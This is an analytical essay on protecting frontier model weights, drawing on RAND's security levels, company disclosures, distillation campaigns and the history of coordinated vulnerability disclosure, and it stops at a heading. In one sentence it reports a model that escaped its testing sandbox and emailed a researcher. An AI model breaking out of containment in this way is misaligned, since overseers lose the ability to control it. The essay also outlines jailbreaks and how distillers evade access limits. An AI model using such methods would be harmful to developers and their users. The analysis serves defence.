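# Security norms for protecting frontier model weights: what the history of information security offers

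## Model weights, how they can be stolen, and how well they are protected now

Model weights are the numbers that an AI system learns during training. A language model such as Claude or GPT consists of its weights and an architecture, which specifies a very long series of multiplications and additions that use those weights. To answer a question, a computer converts the text into numbers, performs these calculations and converts the result back into words. If a capable model and a useless one share an architecture, the difference between them lies almost entirely in their weights. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable of their time, mostly keep the weights on servers they own or rent, and sell the models' answers rather than copies of the weights.

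Anyone who copies a model's weights can use the model without the company that developed it. That makes weights a target for criminals, competitors and above all states. Anthropic, one of the leading developers, concedes that its defences would not hold against the best state attackers. Information security practitioners have worked on similar problems for about four decades. They developed rules for reporting flaws to software makers, centres that coordinate the response to attacks, bodies in which competitors exchange warnings, hacker conferences, and small closed groups of experts. Whether any of these would help protect weights depends on what a thief gains, who could carry out the theft, and how far the companies are from being able to prevent it.

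### Why one copy is enough

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the source of much of the field's vocabulary, singles out the weights among an AI company's assets because they are the product of computing power, training data and algorithmic improvements, all of which are expensive. Rebuilding a model requires all three, but someone who has the weights needs only hardware to run them on and the architecture, which they may be able to infer from the structure of the weights. RAND's figures are dated but show the proportions. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word; four make about three words). At that rate, GPT-4's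 training bill would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

The thief also gets a model with fewer restraints than any customer sees, because many of a commercial model's safeguards are not in the weights file. Classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers are separate programs, as are the systems for logging and account bans. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had identical weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's risk disclosures. Anthropic put Fable on general release behind broad blocking classifiers and kept Mythos for invited organisations, so a thief who took Fable's weights would have had Mythos. Such filters are easy to disconnect from a model, even by accident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that one software flag, meant for internal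 use, switched off both the blocking and the logging on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers, and that Anthropic did not notice for eleven months.

Other restraints are stored in the weights. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, and this behavior is stored in the same numbers as the model's grammar. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further on examples in which it complies, and the developer cannot see this happen. Developers who publish their weights for download accept this risk, which is the subject of CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026).

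A developer cannot take back a stolen copy of its model. Companies can patch flawed software and replace a compromised password so that the old one stops working, but a developer cannot update stolen weights or make them expire. It can fix the vulnerability that allowed the theft, train a successor, warn governments, and sue if it can identify a defendant. None of this stops the copy from working as well as it did on the first day. The copy's relative value does fall, since a model that leads the field this year may be ordinary in two years. That somewhat limits the commercial harm, but it helps much less if the worry is that the model can help somebody build a weapon, because that ability does not fade when a better model appears.

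### RAND's attack vectors and security levels

For RAND, Sella Nevo and five colleagues interviewed 32 people, including national security officials, security staff at frontier AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. They identified 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. They included a vector if they found a real-world case of it, if most of the experts who commented thought it nascent but likely, or if several experts reported cases that never became public.

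The 38 vectors fall into nine categories. Four of these, with 15 vectors between them, are ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing it, for instance through a forgotten copy on a less guarded machine. Unauthorised physical access is the largest category, with seven vectors that range from planting a portable device to an armed break-in or a military takeover. Five vectors involve human intelligence, including bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired. Three go through suppliers. Another three use unusual routes into data or networks, such as eavesdropping on the signals that equipment leaks, or reaching machines that have no outside connection. The remaining five are specific to AI systems, for example a prompt that causes the machine hosting the model to execute code. RAND includes distillation in this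 last category, although training another model on the target's outputs copies its abilities without taking the weights themselves. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that American agencies accused Chinese companies of distillation in September 2026.

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, based on the resources behind an operation. Each security level is the protection that would probably stop attackers in one of these classes and any lower class.

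| Level | Attackers it should stop | An example |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | A hobbyist who sprays the same attack at thousands of targets |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists (OC2) | A capable hacker group on a low-priority job |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | A disgruntled employee, or an industrial espionage outfit |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | An intelligence agency on one of the hundred or more such operations it can run in a year |
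| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions (OC5) | A leading state's team, built for this one target |

SL1 and SL2 mostly consist of standard security practices, applied thoroughly: multifactor authentication, prompt updates, and keeping weights on servers and never on laptops. At SL3, a company has to assume that the attacker already has some access. Few people may access the weights, and only through software that makes copying hard. Sensitive actions need approval from several people, and two independent layers of security protect the weights. SL4 requires isolated storage and hardware that physically limits how fast data can leave. Each level is more expensive and less convenient for researchers than the one before.

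RAND's experts agreed fairly well about weak attackers and much less about strong ones. They disagreed about side-channel attacks, which read secrets from a machine's physical behaviour, and about who has large numbers of zero-days (vulnerabilities that the product's maker does not yet know of, so no fix exists). The scale is therefore least certain at SL4 and SL5, the levels that matter in the argument about states. RAND thought its estimates were more likely too low than too high, because outsiders hear of only a fraction of what states do. It presented the levels as a basis for discussion and said explicitly that they were not a compliance regime. No body certifies a company at SL3, so a rating on the scale is somebody's judgement. A later project, the SL5 Standard, does try to write out the top level in full.

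### Where the companies stand in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has examined how well the two companies protect themselves, told the newspaper that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser and an expert thanked in RAND's 2024 report, thought the companies could do much more and that the government should require it. Reuters could not independently verify the story.

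Anthropic disputed this account of the assessments, replying that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. The objection is partly fair, because much of what separates SL2 from SL3 is invisible from outside, such as how many employees can reach the weights, whether one person can approve an export alone, and whether anybody reads the logs. An outside assessor could easily mark a company down for lacking a control that it has, but could also miss gaps that nobody outside would think to look for, like the eleven months without filters. In any case, the objection concerns whether Anthropic is at level 3 or slightly below it, and Anthropic has given its own answer on whether it could stop a determined state.

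An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, describes the company's current protections. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic designed them against cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not against sophisticated insiders or state attackers who chain novel zero-days. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer, itself included, meets the bar of protecting against those attackers.

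ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), Anthropic's name for these protections, is easily confused with RAND's SL3, but it is a separate standard and covers fewer insider threats. RAND expects a system at SL3 to stop insider threats. Anthropic at first excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from its security standard. In May 2025 it widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, according to the version history of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026). A company could therefore fully meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3, which is consistent with the reported rating.

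When it activated ASL-3, Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Many are established practice elsewhere, such as requiring two people to authorise access to the weights. A less common one is a limit on egress bandwidth, the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are so large, this limit can slow a theft considerably. Copying two terabytes takes under six hours at 100 megabytes a second but about 23 days at one megabyte a second, during which somebody may notice. Anthropic called its version preliminary. RAND's benchmark for SL4 includes a limit enforced by hardware.

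Anthropic expects model weights to become harder to protect, for three reasons. New computing capacity keeps coming online with providers whose security varies, which gives attackers more places to try. Models improve faster than defences mature, which helps attackers. And as companies check their customers more strictly and make distillation more difficult, legitimate ways to get at a model's abilities become harder to use, so stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

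Anthropic plans to strengthen its security but has not promised to reach SL4 or SL5. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists many security improvements, and the company aims to achieve "a strong majority" of them by July 2027. In May 2026 its staff doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October they had built a prototype of the company's main workflows under extreme security practices, and they planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. They had spent most of the effort on finding out how much isolation reduces productivity and had not concentrated on equally strong physical security. Anthropic writes of its present protections that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". There is less evidence about OpenAI, and what is relevant here comes mostly from the Financial Times account.

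### Known leaks and thefts

By 2024, RAND had identified one irreversible leak of a leading model and a second that it considered arguable. In March 2023, the weights of Meta's language model LLaMA appeared online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024, the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked one of Mistral's models. In both cases, the developer had given a copy to outsiders and somebody passed it on; as far as anyone has established, nobody broke into the developer's systems.

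The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, listed no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025. This is consistent with RAND's count if theft means taking weights from the developer's own systems. The 2026 disclosures and press accounts described here include no confirmed theft, but they do include a near miss. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, a credential that lets a program send requests to a model. The key gave them access for roughly two weeks to Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it, and that nobody took weights. Anthropic ended the contractors'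 use of the model by cutting off their access, which would not have worked if they had copied the weights.

A model could in principle also copy its own weights out. The Next Web mentions an Anthropic model that escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment used for testing, and emailed a researcher. The running model reached the network, but there is no report that its weights left the sandbox.

The absence of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that no weights have been stolen. Several of RAND's national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Most long-running state intrusions go undiscovered for years. A company that has lost its weights to an intelligence service may not know it, and if it does, it has reasons not to disclose the theft.

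### Three kinds of problem, and four questions

People use "AI vulnerability" for several quite different things, and a norm that suits one of them can be useless for another.

An infrastructure vulnerability is a weakness in the software, hardware or accounts used to store, train or run a model. One example is the flaw in the data collection platform that gave the contractors their key, a route Anthropic closed on the day it learned of it. A model flaw is a way to make the model itself violate its developer's policy. The usual example is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards. Between April and September 2026, Anthropic offered outsiders bounties for getting past its bioweapons classifiers. Developers can seldom fix a model flaw by correcting a line of code, so they retrain something and hope the fix generalises. Weight theft, the unauthorised copying of weights out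 of the developer's control, is an event rather than a flaw. It happened with LLaMA. An infrastructure vulnerability can lead to weight theft, but a model flaw rarely does.

Some cases fit more than one of these categories. In October 2026, researchers at the security company Xint described a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue it. The flaw let them move traces of one model's reasoning to another model, which might make distillation cheaper (Townsend, 2026, *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*). This weakness in the infrastructure exposed the model's abilities without any weights being taken.

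Security people built their norms around infrastructure vulnerabilities, mostly in ordinary software. Four questions help determine how far each norm applies to model weights.

1. Can anyone repair the damage after disclosure? Publishing a software flaw gives attackers an opening, but it also gets users to install the patch, and after a while the benefit outweighs the harm. For stolen weights there is no patch, so disclosure has to justify itself in some other way, for instance by helping other companies close the same hole.

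2. Are there many independent finders? If several people are likely to come across the same flaw, keeping it secret buys little time. Model flaws seem to be of this sort. Anthropic compared an automated system with the best human entries to its bounties, and the system matched or beat them in all 24 comparisons, within 24 to 48 hours each. A path into one company's private network may have a single finder, who is the attacker.

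3. Do the victims share the same component? One warning about a cloud service or a chip that every AI company uses can protect them all. A warning about a misconfigured server at one company does less for the others, unless they have made the same mistake.

4. Can participants speak without helping the attacker? Anthropic listed ten weight-security controls in its August report, then redacted caveats on six of them without identifying the six. It also withheld the details of certain weaknesses in its internal monitoring, to keep them out of search engines and out of the training data of future models.

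## What should be secret and what should be open

Anthropic's redactions fit poorly with how security specialists usually think about secrecy. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing harm. Only the key, a short secret that users can change at will, had to stay private. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system being used". *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) recounts how the idea spread from ciphers to computer security in general. "Security by obscurity", which means relying on attackers not knowing how a system works, became a pejorative term.

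Hiding a design helps a little because, as Hall and colleagues grant, attackers have more to do if they must work out how a system functions before they can look for flaws. But designers who rely on secrecy lose their protection as soon as somebody reveals the design, and they may not notice. Secrecy also keeps out the people who would have found the mistakes. When NIST, the American standards agency, selects new encryption algorithms, it publishes all the candidates and invites cryptographers everywhere to break them, over several rounds. However, the security writer Bruce Schneier has noted that open code is safer only if people actually study it and its developers promptly fix what they find.

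### Key, design or message

Weights resemble a cryptographic key in that they sit in a single file that very few people need to handle directly. Miles Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, compares them with the private keys of root certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites. Those keys would be worth billions to a thief, and much of the world's online commerce depends on them, yet the authorities routinely keep them safe. Unlike a key, however, weights are valuable in themselves, and their owner cannot make a stolen copy useless by replacing them.

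Weights also resemble a design, since they determine what the system does. *How Should you Protect your Machine Learning Models and IP?* (Pete Warden, 2022) advised product teams to treat model files like compiled executables and to guard their training data like source code. That is sensible for a small model in a consumer product, where the main worry is that a competitor will learn how to build a better one. It suits a frontier model less well, because the model file is itself what an attacker most wants.

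Model weights resemble the message that a cipher protects, which Kerckhoffs never proposed publishing. On this reading, his principle leaves the weights secret and applies to everything around them: the approval rules, the isolated servers, and the limits on outgoing data. The weights should stay safe even if a full description of these protections leaks, because a state that wants the description can recruit somebody who knows it. Redacting known weaknesses is a reasonable way to hinder attackers while engineers fix them, but it is a poor substitute for the fix.

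Hall and colleagues describe a case in which the same field needed both openness and secrecy. Around 2000, many organisations believed that they could safely publish personal records once they had removed the names. Researchers then identified individuals in data from Netflix, AOL and population registers, and published their methods. Publishing the methods was useful because it changed practice in industry and research, and later work produced stricter mathematical definitions of privacy. But releasing the datasets was a mistake because nobody could withdraw them afterwards, and the same would be true of model weights.

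The line between a system and its private data is harder to draw in AI, however. Hall and colleagues point out that an untrained model is not enough to analyse how the trained one behaves, because biases and memorised text come from the training data. Keeping weights secret therefore prevents some useful scrutiny, since outsiders can question the model and study its answers but cannot examine its internals. The paper is about transparency in general rather than weight security, and its lessons do not amount to a case for publishing frontier models. Hall and colleagues accept that computer security has no counterpart to the fear that spreading a technology could create an existential risk.

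### Muffett's case against protecting weights

Some security people draw a stronger conclusion from their field's history. Alec Muffett's essay *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless* (30 January 2025) responded to RAND's 2024 report by claiming that protecting weights will matter less as models improve. Muffett has worked with large computer systems since 1985 and argues mostly from experience.

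1. RAND's advice is good for ordinary secrets. Muffett would happily apply it to a company's strategy document or personnel database.
2. Frontier weights are too "big and conceptual" for it, and their abilities will spread anyway. Less than two years after LLaMA leaked, hobbyists were running a 671-billion-parameter model on $1,500 PCs.
3. Owners and governments have already lost three contests of this kind, over Unix source code, cryptography, and copied music and films.
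4. In the closest case, Unix, an open rival overtook the secretive vendors, and they never recovered.
5. The way to stay ahead is therefore to give models away and innovate faster than everyone else. Companies that rely on politicians and lawyers to protect their lead will lose it.

The last step is about commercial leadership, so even if it is entirely right, it doesn't settle what to do about a model that helps people build weapons. The example in the second step is also weaker evidence about theft than it looks, because the 671-billion-parameter model was DeepSeek's and DeepSeek had published the weights itself. The example does support the claim that substitutes arrive quickly. The rest of the argument depends on the precedents, which differ in how many people lawfully held the secret, whether anyone built an independent substitute, and what the delay was worth.

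AT&T owned Unix, an operating system that university computers ran in the 1970s and 1980s. Researchers needed its source code, so AT&T and other vendors supplied it under strict licences. By Muffett's account, most people ignored the restrictions and passed copies to each other. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks followed this pattern, though far fewer people have copies of a model that never leaves its developer's servers. Unix eventually lost out to Linux, which programmers had written independently, and not to leaked copies of its own code. Muffett dates the effort to keep the source code secret from about 1975 to about 1995 and regards it as pointless hassle. But the secret kept some of its commercial value for those twenty years, and a much shorter delay could matter for a dangerous model.

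Export controls on cryptography had even less chance of succeeding. Researchers had published the underlying mathematics, and many of the people who held the code wanted to spread it. Hizonner, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, listed how PGP, an encryption program, differed from a frontier model: it ran on any computer, its source code fitted in a book, and plenty of programmers could have rewritten it. A frontier model takes a data centre to train and unusually powerful hardware to run, and its owners mostly want to keep it to themselves. The cryptography controls did give governments some extra years, but how much intelligence agencies gained from them is not public.

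The legal side of this precedent is also disputed. Courts in the late 1990s considered whether the First Amendment protected source code as speech. An essay in Lawfare argues that any such protection should not extend to weights, because people use source code to explain ideas to each other, while weights only instruct machines. Muffett replied in a post headed "Poppycock", predicting that people would print weights on T-shirts by 2026. Printing a trillion-weight model this way would take 100 million shirts, at 10,000 numbers per shirt.

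Copy protection for music and films depends on the hardest of these secrets to keep. The publisher sells every customer an encrypted copy and a device that can decrypt it, so one customer who defeats the device can supply everybody else with copies as good as the original. Studios presumably persist because a film earns much of its money early, so even a short delay in copying is worth money. This precedent fits a model that a developer installs on customers' machines. A model that stays on the developer's servers is more like a film that the studio shows only in its own cinemas, where people could still film the screen.

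### How far behind the open models are

Muffett's point about substitutes holds up better than the rest of the argument. The substitutes for a frontier model are open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *Open-weight models*, a collection of measurements by the research group Epoch AI, puts them about three months behind the best closed models in October 2025. For the first months of 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, or 8 points on an index that combines many benchmarks, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

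Cyber abilities matter more to defenders than a general average, and open models lag somewhat further behind the frontier in them. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) judged that GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, was the most cyber-capable open model at the time of testing. On narrow tasks, it performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. AISI estimated an overall lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind, so it is unclear whether the gap is closing.

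Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the companies Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, found in a broader assessment that GLM-5.2 was significantly less capable than the strongest closed models, including some already on sale, such as Opus 4.8. Both results could be right if GLM-5.2 is good at the specific tasks that security companies test but weaker at long, difficult attacks.

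The half-year lag exists partly because the weights are secret, which is one answer if Muffett replies that half a year is hardly worth the trouble. If outsiders could copy each new model on the day its developer finished it, there would be no lag. The published figures also compare models that developers have released or shown to testers, whereas a thief inside a developer's network might take one that nobody outside has seen. Developers may also stop releasing open models. Alibaba, which publishes many of its Qwen models, offers Qwen3-Max only as a service.

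A model that is six months old can still do a lot of damage. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. For six releases, the model turned them into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, for roughly $1,000 each. Stronger weight security at Anthropic or OpenAI would not have prevented this.

### Copying a model through its answers

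Distillation also limits what secrecy can protect, because it needs only a model's answers. It is a standard technique. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) cited Google's faster, cheaper Gemini Flash models, which Google distils from its larger Gemini models. Academics also distil commercial models for research. The dispute is about competitors distilling a developer's models in bulk, against its terms.

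On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American frontier models. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies say the companies have extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. Z.ai allegedly took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 alone. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that Moonshot allegedly used 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to train its Kimi models. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

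To get around access limits, the companies spread their requests over many accounts and bought access from resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. When a provider blocked one route, the traffic switched to another automatically. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the companies also asked models to write out the reasoning behind answers already given, because a record of the reasoning is more useful for training a student model than the answer. MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

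This is hard to stop, probably because each account's use can look ordinary, and a provider can detect the campaign only if it can connect the accounts. Fox News reported that earlier in 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which many legitimate programmers would exceed.

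The agencies concluded that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", a weaker claim than state direction, and SecureWorld notes that they gave no direct evidence of that awareness. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment.

The agencies advise providers who suspect distillation to alter their answers subtly, without telling the customer, so that the answers are less useful for training. This is a form of security by obscurity, because it works only while the distiller cannot tell that the answers have been altered. A distiller who has read the advisory can send the same questions through unrelated accounts and compare the results. And, as The Next Web objects, a customer wrongly suspected of distillation gets worse answers and has no way of finding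 out.

Distillation complicates the comparison with Linux. If the agencies are right, DeepSeek used American models' answers to train V3 and R1, 671-billion-parameter models of the kind Muffett cites, so these were not wholly independent substitutes. Followers who need a leader's answers may fall further behind when the leader restricts access. This is a reason to check customers and limit access, but even perfect protection of the weights would not prevent distillation.

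Distillation also gives the copier less than the weights would. The copier needs its own base model and the computing power to train it, and that model learns only from the answers collected. Brundage adds that even if DeepSeek did distil OpenAI's o1 to make R1, which had not been conclusively shown when the essay appeared, R1 still scored below OpenAI's best models. In 2026, after nearly two years of alleged distillation on this scale, open models were still some months behind, though nobody knows how far behind they would have been without it. Nobody can distil a model they cannot query, so if a developer keeps its strongest model for internal use, others can copy it only by stealing it.

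### Ideas are harder to contain than files

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), published by RAND in July 2026, extends the framework of the earlier report on weights to the methods that produce both the weights and the answers. It defines algorithmic insights as the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, such as a better architecture, a way of cleaning training data, or a method of training a finished model to reason. Between 2012 and 2023, improvements in algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. On that trend, a company that obtained a year's worth of a rival's insights could match a result with about a third of the computing power.

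Weights are large and can stay in one place, while insights are spread over code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Participants in RAND's workshop observed that the idea behind the transformer, the architecture of modern language models, is compact enough to leak in a phone call or a conversation at a party. The 20 experts the researchers consulted rated threats involving people as highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors and set out five insight security levels, parallel to the five for weights. The main defence throughout is compartmentalisation, in which each employee learns only what the job requires, so that few people know a complete method.

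Keeping algorithmic insights secret places a heavy burden on a research organisation. At the top two security levels it could mean isolated facilities and restrictions on travel and communication, and the researchers expect it to conflict with productivity more sharply than weight security does. It also leaves fewer colleagues able to spot mistakes or suggest improvements. Brundage thinks protecting most algorithmic secrets would not be worth the burden. RAND takes no position on which secrets to protect, but notes that a developer might reasonably secure its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2.

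Kerckhoffs's distinction between design and key is useful here. Insights are like the design, and a prudent developer would assume that rivals will learn most of them, through departing staff if not through spies. A stolen insight is useful only to somebody with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, while stolen weights work immediately. But an insight can improve every later model its new owner trains, so it may be worth more to a well-equipped state than any single set of weights.

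### What a delay is worth

Brundage responds to people who think weight security is hopeless or pointless by arguing that developers need to protect only the weights of a few of the strongest models, well enough that stealing them costs much more than training an equivalent. Brundage cites a reported cost of around a billion dollars for Stuxnet, the sabotage operation against Iran's uranium enrichment. Training runs are approaching or passing that sum, so a theft on the same scale could soon cost less than training an equivalent model. Comparing costs is an imperfect test, because a country that cannot buy enough chips might pay more for weights than they cost to train.

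Whether a delay of several months is worth this effort depends on how people use the time. AISI describes the lag as time in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before others get similar abilities without the safeguards. This is plausible in software, where defenders can use the stronger model to find vulnerabilities and developers can repair them. The benefit shrinks if only a few organisations get access, or if those who run the vulnerable systems are slow to update. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports both sides of the argument. Clem Delangue, head of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, says the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, and that such systems can protect millions of others. A critic, Papadatos, answers that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware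 gang can.

The case for a short delay is weaker for biological weapons, since it is hard to see what defence anyone would finish in six months. Dangerous abilities would have to be kept from attackers for much longer, and closed developers cannot do that alone. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards block fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models it compared. If an open model gains a dangerous ability, guarding the closed model that had it first no longer keeps that ability from anyone.

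This suggests that developers should put the strictest controls on their newest models, especially those that they have not released and that nobody can distil. Once open models can do everything an older model can, a developer loses little by relaxing the controls on the older model and spending the effort on protecting its successor.

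## How software security settled on coordinated disclosure

People who find flaws in software have argued for decades about whether to delay publishing them, and for how long. The finder can tell the vendor (the company or volunteer project that maintains the product), tell the public, sell the discovery, or keep quiet. If the finder publishes at once, attackers may use the flaw before a fix exists, but if only the vendor knows, it may never write one. After a series of disputes, most large companies now favour coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. The length of that deadline is in dispute again, and in November 2026 Google and Anthropic announced that they would shorten theirs.

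The argument for discussing security flaws openly is older than computers. *History of Vulnerability Disclosure*, a timeline by the security company Duo Security, begins in 1853 with the locksmith Alfred Hobbs, who thought that open discussion of weak locks helped the public because it led people to invent better ones.

### From closed lists to Bugtraq

In the late 1980s, researchers and system administrators shared news of vulnerabilities on closed mailing lists. Members of one list, Zardoz, disagreed about how much detail to post. Some only hinted at a new flaw, fearing that the message would reach an attacker. Others thought the list was useless unless everybody posted full details. Both sides had a point, since an administrator cannot use a hint to check whether a machine is vulnerable, and a list with members all over the world will probably leak. Zardoz's last recorded issue dates from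 1991.

The Bugtraq mailing list, started in 1993, was open to anyone. Subscribers posted vulnerabilities there, often with working exploit code and sometimes without warning the vendor. This practice became known as full disclosure. *Software Vulnerabilities* (Cencini, Yu and Chan, 2005) gives supporters' two main arguments: users who know of a flaw can protect themselves by switching off the affected software, and publicity forces the vendor to act. Finders also had a selfish reason to publish early, because credit for a discovery brings jobs and customers, and a finder who waits for the vendor may lose that credit to somebody else.

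The complaint about vendors came from experience. For more than a decade, Google's researchers let vendors choose the publication date. Project Zero (2019), the Google team that later adopted a deadline, recalls that many fixes took over six months and that vendors never fixed some flaws.

### The first deadlines

By the end of the 1990s, some people who found vulnerabilities were writing down how long they would wait before publishing them. In 1999 the Nomad Mobile Research Centre, a hacker group, promised vendors a month's notice of very serious problems. The best-known early policy came from a researcher who called himself rain forest puppy. Vendors had complained that they "were never given a chance", or that an unwritten rule entitled them to some number of days. He responded with *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure* (2000), in which he told the Bugtraq mailing list exactly what to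 expect in future.

The second version, *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0*, followed in October 2000, after more than 400 suggestions from readers. It gave vendors five working days to answer a report and then required an update at least every five working days. Vendors did not have to fix anything in that time. As long as they kept talking, the finder would normally give them the time they needed. In the policy, rain forest puppy told vendors who wanted more than five days that "you don't have *anything* technically", since the finder was free to publish immediately.

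The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a publicly funded body that passes reports between finders and vendors, set a fixed deadline instead. From 9 October 2000, it would publish every vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. Polite updates from a vendor could keep rain forest puppy from publishing for a long time, but they did not extend CERT/CC's deadline. CERT/CC did make exceptions, publishing sooner if attackers were already using the flaw and later if the repair meant changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system.

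CERT/CC (2000) explained that people who found vulnerabilities and saw no responsible way to publish them often felt they had to go public to coerce the vendor. It thought a 45-day deadline was already hard for a large organisation to meet and that a shorter one would not help. It also refused to distribute exploits, code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, because in its experience they harmed many more people than they helped. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still has the 45-day rule.

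### "Information anarchy" and the attempt at a standard

A year later, Microsoft tried to turn opinion against full disclosure. Several worms, programs that spread by themselves from machine to machine, had just caused enormous damage. One of them, Code Red, infected 359,104 machines in less than 14 hours. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001), Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, blamed people who published step-by-step instructions for exploiting software flaws. He pointed out that the worms used the published techniques, in some cases with the same file names and code.

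Culp then answered the arguments for full disclosure. He argued that administrators can apply a patch or workaround without knowing how the flaw works, just as people can take aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache. Publicity also hadn't led users to protect themselves, since few had installed the patches, some of which vendors had released as much as a year before the worms struck. And if openness about flaws always led to attacks, he warned, vendors would stop being open. Culp still wanted people to publish which products had a flaw, what an attacker could do with it and how to guard against it, but not instructions for exploiting it.

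The evidence about copied code is strong, but the old patches also count against part of Culp's argument. If patches existed before the worms, waiting for the vendor's patch before publishing details would not have stopped the worms. Only permanent silence about the details could have helped, and even that would have delayed attackers for a limited time, because a skilled attacker can compare the software before and after a patch and work out what the vendor changed. The Register's *MS ‘Security Framework’ is another .NET vulnerability* (2001) reported that large companies and security vendors welcomed the essay and nearly everyone else panned it.

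In February 2002, Steve Christey of MITRE, a non-profit that supports the US government, and Chris Wysopal of the security company @stake tried to write neutral rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process* (Christey and Wysopal, 2002) set out duties for vendors, finders, customers and coordinators, the third parties who step in when a vendor does not answer or when the vendor and finder are in dispute. Christey and Wysopal submitted the draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, but withdrew it the next month (Fisher, *Security Proposal in Jeopardy*, 2002).

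No single set of rules for disclosing vulnerabilities emerged. Cencini and colleagues compared six policies and proposals in 2005. In 2010 Microsoft changed the name of its preferred practice from "responsible disclosure", which implied that other approaches were irresponsible, to "coordinated vulnerability disclosure". Formal standards followed. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how vendors receive reports and tell users about fixes, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers how they investigate the reports and repair the product.

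### A disclosure, step by step

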